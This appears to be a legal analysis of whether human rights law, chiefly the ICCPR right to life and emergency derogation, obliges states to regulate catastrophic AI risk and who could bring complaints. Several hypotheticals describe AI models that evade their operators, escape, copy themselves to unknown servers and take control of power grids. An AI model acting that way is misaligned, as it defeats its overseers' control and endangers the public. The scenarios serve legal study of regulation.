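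Chaudhry and colleagues compared 139 countries and found that states that derogated generally set time limits and respected the rights that no state may suspend. States that did not derogate were more likely to discriminate, leave measures open-ended and violate those rights. Notification may have encouraged restraint by attracting scrutiny, but governments that notified may already have been more careful. Earlier research, mostly on conflicts and natural disasters, had found more abuse among states that derogated, so the result may not apply to an AI emergency.

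Governments also relied on international advice. Comstock found that states were more likely to derogate as the World Health Organization issued more statements and as deaths rose worldwide, while the severity of the outbreak at home generally made no significant difference. No international body has comparable experience with AI emergencies. A government would depend more on its own experts and on AI companies, and would find it harder to show that its proclamation of an emergency rested on the "objective assessment" that paragraph 62 of the Siracusa Principles requires.

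### A slowly growing risk

Suppose each new generation of models is better than the last at helping people make pathogens and at evading its operators. A government's scientists estimate that the yearly chance of a catastrophe has risen from 0.5% to 2% in five years. Nothing has gone badly wrong yet, but the government wants to stop all training of larger models until someone finds a reliable way to control them.

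Paragraph 54 of the Siracusa Principles nearly rules out derogation for AI risk. Each measure must address an actual, clear, present or imminent danger, and a state may not impose one merely because of "an apprehension of potential danger". A precautionary pause is by definition a response to potential danger. A 2% yearly chance of catastrophe, for example, is a potential danger, even though it may be an excellent reason to act.

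Article 4 applies "in time of public emergency", which most naturally means an emergency that has begun. This reading supports paragraph 54, though the government could object that the paragraph is only the view of the experts who met in Siracusa, and that neither article 4 nor General Comment 29 repeats its wording. The UN Human Rights Committee also requires derogations to be temporary, with a return to normal as their main objective. Knowledge of how to train powerful models will not disappear, so this emergency would last until someone found a way to control them, which could take decades.

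A better argument for the government is that a danger can be imminent before it has killed anyone. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Kingdom derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Al-Qaeda had not yet attacked the country. In A. and Others v. United Kingdom (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that there was an emergency and held that a state does not have to wait for a disaster before responding. But the British government was responding to an existing group that had just killed thousands of people elsewhere, which is a much more specific threat than a forecast about models that nobody has built. The government still lost the case, because it had detained only foreigners although some British citizens posed a similar threat.

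A government could also cite Georgia, which in 2006 derogated from freedom of movement and other rights because of avian flu, a virus that rarely spread between people. According to Comstock, the Committee did not challenge the derogation. But the Committee's silence is weak authority, and no other state derogated over that outbreak.

Even an imminent danger would not justify emergency powers if ordinary limitations on rights, such as a power to block dangerous releases, could deal with it (paragraph 53). Many limits on a company's training runs restrict no Covenant right, so a state could impose them without suspending any.

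An emergency also would not excuse a badly drafted ban. Article 15 of the Covenant, which no state may suspend, requires criminal offences to be clear and precise. A law that threatened engineers with prison for building "superintelligence" without adequately defining it would still fail this requirement during a proclaimed emergency. Article 15 also bars a state from punishing engineers for training a model if doing so was legal at the time.

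None of this prevents ordinary regulation. Paragraphs 53 and 54 govern derogations, so an AI company that quoted paragraph 54 against a licensing law would be misapplying it. Ordinary limitations do not require an imminent danger, and paragraph 53 favours them over derogation.

Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom's recommendations of 18 November would let the state order an immediate shutdown of dangerous models and cap recursive self-improvement. These proposals are not law, and despite the word "emergency", they would not by themselves suspend anyone's Covenant rights.

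### An AI system that is already doing damage

The position would change if an AI system got into the computers that run a country's hospitals and electricity grid, and engineers could not remove it. If half the country had no power, hospitals everywhere had lost access to patients' records and people were dying, the danger would very probably meet paragraph 39, because it would be actual, affect the whole population and threaten both lives and basic institutions. A blackout in one city might not, however deadly, because most of the population would be unaffected.

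The government could still do a lot without derogating. An order to switch off a company's data centres would not normally limit anyone's Covenant rights. A short curfew could be an ordinary limitation on freedom of movement to protect public order. The government could also compel engineers to help repair the grid, because the Covenant's ban on forced labour does not cover service required in an emergency that threatens the life or well-being of the community.

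Derogation would be useful if the government needed to go beyond what ordinary limitations allow. For example, cutting off the whole country's internet for several weeks might restrict expression too broadly for article 19, even if it were the only way to stop the system from spreading. The government would have to show that disconnecting the infected networks would not be enough. It would also have to arrange another way for people to call an ambulance, since the shutdown could itself cause deaths.

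If a power failure kept courts from hearing cases on time, the state could try to derogate from the rule that police must bring anyone arrested on a criminal charge promptly before a judge. It could not take away a detainee's right to ask a court to decide without delay whether the detention is lawful, because the Human Rights Committee treats this right as essential to protecting the rights that no state may suspend. Paragraph 70 of the Siracusa Principles also prohibits indefinite detention and trials without the presumption of innocence.

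A harder case is a model that has escaped, copied itself to unknown computers and gained access to the power grid's controls, but has not yet used them. The danger is arguably imminent, because the model already has the means to cause mass deaths and nobody can stop it. A model that had only scored well on a hacking test in a secure laboratory would not pose the same danger.

Officials can make that distinction only if they hear about an escape quickly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that California's SB 53 requires companies to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Such a report could give a government the specific evidence it needs for a proclamation. But if the model could act within minutes, the proclamation would come too late, and a shutdown power already in force would be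 much more useful.

### The right to life during an emergency

The right to life allows no derogation, so even in an emergency, soldiers could not shoot unarmed technicians merely for refusing to leave a data centre the government wanted to close.

An emergency can still affect whether a death is arbitrary, as the UN Human Rights Committee explained in paragraph 67 of General Comment 36. Suppose officials cut the power to a district to stop an AI system that is disabling hospitals across the country. They warn residents and send ambulances for people who depend on ventilators at home, but one patient dies before help arrives. Cutting the power would have been indefensible without the emergency, but the death might not be arbitrary if officials had no safer way to stop the system and did what they could for the patients. They would have a much weaker defence if they had forgotten that people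 in the district used ventilators.

The emergency may also change which protective measures the state owes. A government with few engineers could reasonably have them restore hospital power before inspecting other AI companies. But it might owe people additional protection, such as emergency generators and warnings about unsafe equipment. Paragraph 67 does not specify whether the duty grows or shrinks, so a government cannot treat the emergency as a general excuse for doing less.

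A derogation also may not weaken other rights that help to protect life. The state must still investigate deaths, prosecute those responsible where appropriate and provide a remedy. These duties would apply to the company whose system disabled the hospitals and to the officials who cut the power.

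## Whose lives are covered, and who could hold a state to its duties?

Companies in the United States and China build most frontier AI, but an engineered pandemic or an escaped model could kill people in any country. A woman in Nairobi has no vote in either country, and her government cannot inspect a laboratory in San Francisco. Human rights law helps her only if the United States owes her a duty and a court or committee can hear her complaint.

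### People in other countries

In paragraph 22 of General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee interprets the duty to protect life as covering people outside a state's territory. A state must take appropriate measures over activities on its territory that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on those people's right to life. The paragraph expressly includes the activities of companies based there.

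Paragraph 63 uses similar words to define who is subject to a state's jurisdiction. An older test asked whether the state controlled the person, as police control a prisoner, or the territory, as an occupying army does. Paragraph 63 requires only that the state control the person's enjoyment of the right to life. The Center for Global Law and Justice considers this arguably an expansion of the older test. American regulators control neither the people nor the territory of Nairobi, but they may be able to stop a company from training a model that endangers people there.

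In the interview *Human Rights, Deprivation of Life and National Security* (Goodman, Heyns and Shany), Committee members Christof Heyns and Yuval Shany confirmed that the Covenant now reaches situations that the European Court's test would leave out. The Committee had already taken this approach to American drone strikes and to foreign surveillance by the United States and Britain. Those examples involved the state's own forces or spies acting abroad, and the approach is harder to apply to a government that merely leaves a company alone at home.

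The Committee applied paragraph 63 in A.S. and Others v. Italy (2020). In October 2013 a boat carrying more than 400 people sank in a part of the Mediterranean where Malta was responsible for rescues. The passengers had phoned the Italian authorities, who referred them to Malta. An Italian navy ship about an hour away did not reach them in time, and more than 200 people died. A majority of the Committee held that the passengers were within Italy's jurisdiction and that Italy had violated their right to life. But the phone calls had helped create what the Committee called a special relationship of dependency. People endangered by a foreign AI company have no such contact with the government that could stop it.

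Much depends on the word "direct". According to a record of the UN Human Rights Committee's drafting debate, an earlier draft of General Comment 36 required a "direct, significant and foreseeable" effect. The final version keeps "direct" but leaves out "significant", which makes no difference when the danger is mass death. If a model trained in California copies itself to servers in Kenya and shuts down a hospital, its effect is fairly direct. If a terrorist in a third country uses the model to make a pathogen, the effect is less direct, because the terrorist's decision comes between the company and the deaths. A complainant could argue that the government should have foreseen exactly this danger, but the Committee has not decided the question.

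The Human Rights Committee has been strict about evidence in complaints about companies' conduct abroad. In Yassin v. Canada (2017), Palestinian villagers complained that Canada had failed to control two Quebec companies that were building homes in an Israeli settlement on their land. The Committee accepted that a state must sometimes prevent its companies from violating rights abroad, but it declared the complaint inadmissible because the villagers had not shown clearly enough how Canada had failed to exercise diligence or how that failure was connected to the harm. A complaint about a foreign AI company would need to show both.

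### The United States' objections

The United States rejects most of this. Under article 2 of the Covenant, a state owes its duties to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The Committee thinks meeting either condition is enough. The United States takes the "and" literally and holds that a person must meet both, which would mean it owes nothing under the Covenant to anyone in Nairobi.

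The drafting history gives this reading some support. A proposal in UVA Law's archive of the drafting papers inserted the words "territory and subject to its" before "jurisdiction". Eleanor Roosevelt, who represented the United States, explained in 1950 that her government did not want to have to legislate for people in countries it was occupying, such as Germany and Japan. That concern has little bearing on AI, because a safety rule for a company in California governs conduct in California, even if it also protects people abroad.

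In October 2017 the United States sent the Committee twenty pages of comments on the draft of General Comment 36. It repeated its position on territory and also objected to the duty to protect people from private actors. The second objection matters more for AI, because it would defeat a complaint by an American citizen as well as one from Kenya. The government also challenged the Committee's authority, arguing in a passage quoted in *The Human Rights Committee, the Right to Life and Nuclear Weapons* (Clark, 2018) that states had not authorised the Committee "to fashion or otherwise determine their treaty obligations" and that anyone who found gaps in the treaty should propose an amendment.

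None of these objections was new. The United States Government's *Observations of the United States of America* (2014), on a draft about detention, had already called the Committee's views "neither primary nor authoritative". According to Just Security, Canada joined the United States that year in disputing the "effective control" test.

The United States is right that the Committee cannot amend the Covenant, but its position on territory is weaker. In a memo from the State Department (2014), written in October 2010 and made public four years later, the department's own legal adviser, Harold Koh, acknowledged that the International Court of Justice, the Committee and several close allies had all questioned the American reading. He concluded that the Covenant does bind the United States abroad in some circumstances.

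But Koh's alternative would not help the woman in Nairobi much. He thought the duty to *respect* rights applied wherever the state had effective control over a person or situation. The duty to *ensure* rights, which includes protecting people from companies, applied in his view only to individuals who were both on the state's territory and under its jurisdiction. Even if the government adopted his reading, it could still deny that it had a duty to foreigners to regulate its AI companies.

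In 2023 the UN Human Rights Committee regretted that the United States still held to its position, and again asked it to accept that the Covenant can apply abroad. The request referred to conduct by the state's "authorities or agents", a phrase that does not obviously include a private laboratory.

A complainant could turn to customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty. Just Security argues that the United States accepts that customary human rights law applies outside its borders, and Druzin and colleagues count the right to life as part of customary law. Customary law surely forbids governments from killing foreigners arbitrarily, but there is much less evidence that it requires them to regulate companies for foreigners' benefit.

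### Two regional courts disagree

In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights took an even wider view than the Committee. Colombia had asked it about the environmental effects of large construction projects in the Caribbean. In advisory opinion OC-23/17, the court answered that if an activity in one country causes significant environmental damage in another, the people harmed are within the jurisdiction of the state where the activity took place. Jurisdiction rests on that state's ability to control the activity and on a causal link between the activity and the harm.

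Druzin and colleagues conclude that this principle "clearly" covers any threat to life that comes from a state's territory, including AI. The reasoning carries over, since a government can inspect a data centre as easily as a chemical plant. But the opinion concerned the environment, and the United States, China and the United Kingdom have not accepted that court's jurisdiction. The test has spread beyond the Americas. In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted it in Sacchi v. Argentina, a climate complaint by sixteen children against five countries. The committee still dismissed the complaint because the children had not gone to national courts first.

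The European Court of Human Rights refused to follow this approach in Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others (2024). Six young people in Portugal had sued 33 states over climate change. The Court accepted that each government ultimately controls the emissions from its territory and that these emissions affect people abroad. But it held that this did not bring the applicants within the jurisdiction of the 32 states other than Portugal. Otherwise, it reasoned, people almost anywhere could bring claims against any European government, and governments could not foresee to whom they owed duties. The claim against Portugal failed because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts.

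Someone bringing an AI complaint would need to sue only one or two states, which is an advantage over the applicants in Duarte Agostinho. Greenhouse gases come from every country, while a dangerous training run takes place in identifiable buildings under one government's authority. But the Court was worried about the number of possible claimants, and an AI catastrophe could produce as many as climate change. A Kenyan who sued the United Kingdom in Strasbourg would therefore probably lose at this stage, though a Londoner would not face this problem.

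### People not yet born

The Committee mentioned future generations in paragraph 62 of General Comment 36 but did not say whether people who do not yet exist already hold the right to life. In Neubauer, its 2021 climate decision, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the German state has a duty to protect future generations, but that unborn generations do not yet have fundamental rights of their own to enforce. Expert and political texts, such as the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations (2023) and the UN General Assembly's Declaration on Future Generations (2024), use stronger language but provide no way to bring a complaint.

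The law is easier to apply to people who will be born whatever happens. Suppose a government approves a model in 2027, and in 2035 the model kills a five-year-old girl. She had a full right to life when she died, and the government could hardly defend itself by saying that she did not exist when it approved the model. Similarly, an inspector who passes a defective school building could hardly use that defence if the building injured pupils born after the inspection.

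Article 6 does not cover people who would never be born because humanity had died out. It protects "every human being", and someone who never exists loses no life. The states that drafted the article even rejected a proposal to protect life from conception. Many people who worry about extinction think it is so much worse than a disaster with some survivors because all future generations would be lost. A complaint under article 6 would have to rely instead on the threat to the roughly eight billion people now alive, which ought to be enough to justify any measure the article could require.

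### Which procedures are open

The Committee can consider an individual's complaint only if the state has joined the Covenant's First Optional Protocol, a separate treaty. None of the three countries in the table has joined it.

| State | The Covenant | Complaints by individuals | Complaints by other states | Regional human rights court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ratified in 1992 | Not accepted | Accepted | None |
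| China | Signed in 1998, not ratified | Not accepted | Not accepted | None |
| United Kingdom | Ratified in 1976 | Not accepted | Accepted | European Court of Human Rights |

The UN Human Rights Committee has suggested that the United States join the Optional Protocol, for instance in its 2014 observations. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, so it must not defeat the Covenant's purpose but has not accepted the duties in article 6. The Covenant does apply in Hong Kong and Macao, because it applied there before China took over and China agreed that it would continue to apply.

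Individuals can bring complaints to the Committee against some countries that matter to the AI industry. Canada, South Korea and France, where the AI company Mistral is based, have accepted the complaints procedure. The Netherlands, where ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, has also accepted it. A Dutch resident could argue that exporting those machines without conditions endangers her life. But there are many steps between a machine in a chip factory and a catastrophe, and Yassin suggests that the Committee would want evidence for each one.

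### The nuclear complaints

Even where a state accepts complaints, the person complaining must be a *victim* of a violation, so no one can challenge a policy before the Committee simply in the public interest. The Committee has applied this rule and other conditions to several complaints about nuclear dangers, the closest precedents for a complaint about a technological catastrophe that has not happened.

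E.H.P. v. Canada (1982) concerned Port Hope, a town in Ontario where a state-owned refinery dumped radioactive waste between 1945 and 1952. Builders later used some of the contaminated material, and in 1975 officials found widespread pollution in homes. About 200,000 tons of waste remained in the town, some of it near the public swimming pool. A woman known as E.H.P. complained on behalf of herself, 129 residents who had authorised her, and present and future generations. The Committee thought the case raised serious issues about the duty to protect life and accepted that she could act for the 129. It treated her mention of future generations as an expression of concern and did not decide whether anyone could complain on their behalf. It rejected her complaint because she had not first used the remedies available in Canada.

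In Bordes and Temeharo v. France (1996), two residents of Tahiti complained about underground nuclear tests on the atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa. They feared the explosions would crack the atolls and release radioactive material. The Committee held that a victim must show that the state has already harmed the enjoyment of a right or that such harm is imminent. It found that scientists strongly disagreed about the danger and that it could not determine who was right, so it declared the complaint inadmissible.

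In the third case, Aalbersberg v. the Netherlands (2006), 2,085 citizens argued that the Dutch government's legal position put their lives at risk because it did not regard every use of nuclear weapons as unlawful. The Committee replied that they had to show an existing or imminent violation "specific to each of them", and found that they had not.

In a 1984 comment, which Clark reproduces, the Committee called nuclear weapons one of the greatest threats to the right to life and said states should recognise their production, testing and possession as crimes against humanity. It repeated its concern in Bordes but ruled the two Tahitians' complaint inadmissible. The Committee may therefore agree that a technology could kill millions and still decide that nobody is entitled to complain about it.

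### Would an AI complaint do better?

The obstacle in E.H.P. is the easiest to overcome. A complainant must first go through the national courts, unless they offer no effective remedy or take unreasonably long. That requires time and money, but it does not depend on the science.

Bordes is a more serious problem, because experts disagree about AI at least as strongly as they did about the atolls. The Committee has since become more willing to examine future dangers. It considered the merits of both the Teitiota and Billy complaints, although the complainants lost on the right to life. But it considered the merits in Billy because the islanders were already suffering from floods and erosion, which made further harm "more than a theoretical possibility". Escapes from test environments are evidence that AI developers can lose control, but they have not done comparable harm to any complainant.

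The requirement in Aalbersberg that the danger be specific to each person is even harder to meet. Extinction would kill everyone, so no one can claim to be more exposed than anyone else, and adding thousands of names to the complaint does not help. Oddly, the rule lets residents of one street complain about a factory that threatens them, but may let no one complain about a technology that threatens the whole world. Defenders of the rule can reply that without it, the Committee's part-time members would have to review every government policy that someone considered dangerous.

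A complaint brought before any AI system has seriously hurt anyone would therefore probably be inadmissible. A patient who nearly died in an attack in which an AI system cut the power to her hospital would have a better chance. She could show both personal harm and a real risk of repetition, particularly if the state had left the same system running. She should also challenge a specific failure by the state, as Öneryıldız did, rather than a general position on the law, as the Dutch complainants did.

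### An association before the European Court

The European Court found a partial way around this problem on the same day it decided Duarte Agostinho. In Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland (2024), four older women and an association of more than 2,000 members with an average age of 73 complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. They relied on evidence that heatwaves are especially dangerous to older women.

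The Court rejected the four women's individual complaints. It set a high threshold for qualifying as a victim of climate change: a person had to face severe effects and have a pressing need for individual protection. But it let the association sue, even though the association's members might not have qualified individually. An association can bring such a case if it is lawfully established, exists to defend people's rights against climate change, and genuinely represents those affected. One of the Court's reasons was that the burden of inaction falls on future generations, who cannot take part in today's decisions.

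Switzerland lost on the merits because it had not set a carbon budget or an equivalent limit on national emissions and had missed its earlier targets. The Court based its ruling on the right to private and family life and did not decide whether the right to life applied.

A British association of people worried about AI would like to use the same route. It has a good argument, since an AI catastrophe, like climate change, would affect everyone and could harm people who have no say. The main obstacle is Cannavacciuolo, the Italian waste case, in which the Court refused to let associations sue because its earlier exception was based on the special features of climate change. The association could answer that individual residents of Campania could sue for themselves, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave no one able to do so. It would still face the difficulty that scientists agree less about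 AI than about climate change.

An association cannot bring a complaint in its own name to the Human Rights Committee, because the Optional Protocol allows complaints only from individuals. It can organise a complaint and collect signatures, but each person who signs must qualify as a victim.

### Complaints by states, and periodic reports

Another state would not need to show that it was a victim. The United States and the United Kingdom have agreed that other states may complain about them to the Committee, provided the complaining state has accepted the same procedure. According to Clark, fifty of the Covenant's 172 parties had accepted it by 2018, and none had ever used it. Clark thinks governments fear the diplomatic repercussions and the exposure of their own failings. Under article 41, the Committee tries to bring the two states to a friendly settlement. If that fails, it reports the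 facts and each side's arguments, but does not rule on whether either state violated the Covenant.

Periodic reports are more useful. Every party has to report on how it carries out the Covenant, and the Committee questions its officials in public and then publishes criticisms and recommendations. Campaign groups can send in their own reports, which Clark says Committee members read. Nobody has to be a victim or go to court first. A group could ask the Committee to question the United States about what it does to supervise AI developers. If the Committee made even one recommendation on the subject, it would be applying article 6 to frontier AI for the first time.

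This route can succeed where a complaint has failed, as the example of France shows. Nineteen years after rejecting the complaint from Tahiti, the Committee reviewed France's record, noted that 98.3% of compensation claims from the nuclear tests had been refused, and called for more effective compensation. France loosened the rules in 2017, though Polynesian campaigners had demanded this for years and probably deserve more of the credit than the Committee.

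### National courts

National courts can issue binding orders, so they matter more than any of the international procedures if they are willing to act. American courts are unlikely to act, because the United States declared when it ratified the Covenant that its provisions were not self-executing. Judges therefore cannot enforce them unless Congress passes a law to give them effect, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain (2004). The US Constitution does not provide a substitute, because the Court held in DeShaney v. Winnebago County (1989) that it generally does not oblige the government to protect people from private violence.

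In the United Kingdom, the Human Rights Act lets people rely on the European Convention's right to life in ordinary courts. A judge can find that a public authority has failed in its duty, or declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention, but cannot strike the Act down. The Dutch Supreme Court went further in Urgenda, where it relied on the Convention to uphold an order that the government cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020.

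A few courts have also considered claims from people abroad. Some of the complainants in Neubauer lived in Bangladesh and Nepal. The German court allowed their complaint to proceed and thought it conceivable that Germany owed them some protection, but it did not decide whether Germany did because it found no violation.

If no court will take a case, states can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. A campaign started by law students in the Pacific and taken up by Vanuatu persuaded the UN General Assembly to request the 2025 climate opinion. A similar request on AI would need only a majority in the Assembly, where no country has a veto. The opinion would not be binding and might be vague. When the Court considered nuclear weapons in 1996, counsel for Solomon Islands cited the Committee's 1984 comment, but the judges did not mention it.

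### Do non-binding findings change anything?

Sceptics have plenty of evidence. The United States has kept its territorial reading since at least 1995 despite repeated criticism. Common Dreams' *On Human Rights, UN Committee Gives US Low Grades for Surveillance* (2015) reported that the Committee gave the United States low marks that year for its response to earlier recommendations on surveillance and on detention at Guantánamo Bay. Detainees remained at Guantánamo for years afterwards. Governments resist even binding judgments, as when the Swiss parliament declared, two months after KlimaSeniorinnen, that Switzerland was already doing enough.

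Other findings have led to changes in the law. In Toonen v. Australia, the Committee decided that Tasmania's ban on gay sex violated the right to privacy. The Australian parliament passed a law that year to override the ban, and Tasmania repealed it in 1997. Quebec relaxed its law on commercial signs within months of losing in Ballantyne. Neither government had to obey, but in both places politicians who wanted the change, or would at least accept it, could cite the Committee in support.

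That is probably the most an AI finding could do. It would not stop a government determined to let its companies race ahead, but a senator proposing a licensing law could use it to argue that regulation is a duty. Druzin and colleagues similarly recommend human rights bodies to campaigners as well as litigants. Courts can use such findings too, and Heyns and Shany point out that many non-binding standards become customary law over time. But the finding could also backfire. Opponents of regulation in Washington would quickly call it foreign interference, and a government that has rejected the Committee's authority for decades might reject the policy along with the finding.

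Slowness is a greater weakness. The Torres Strait islanders waited more than three years for their decision, and customary law usually takes much longer to form. The Committee can ask a state to suspend an action while it considers a complaint, but it cannot make the state comply. It decided the case from Tahiti in July 1996, after France had carried out its last nuclear test that January.
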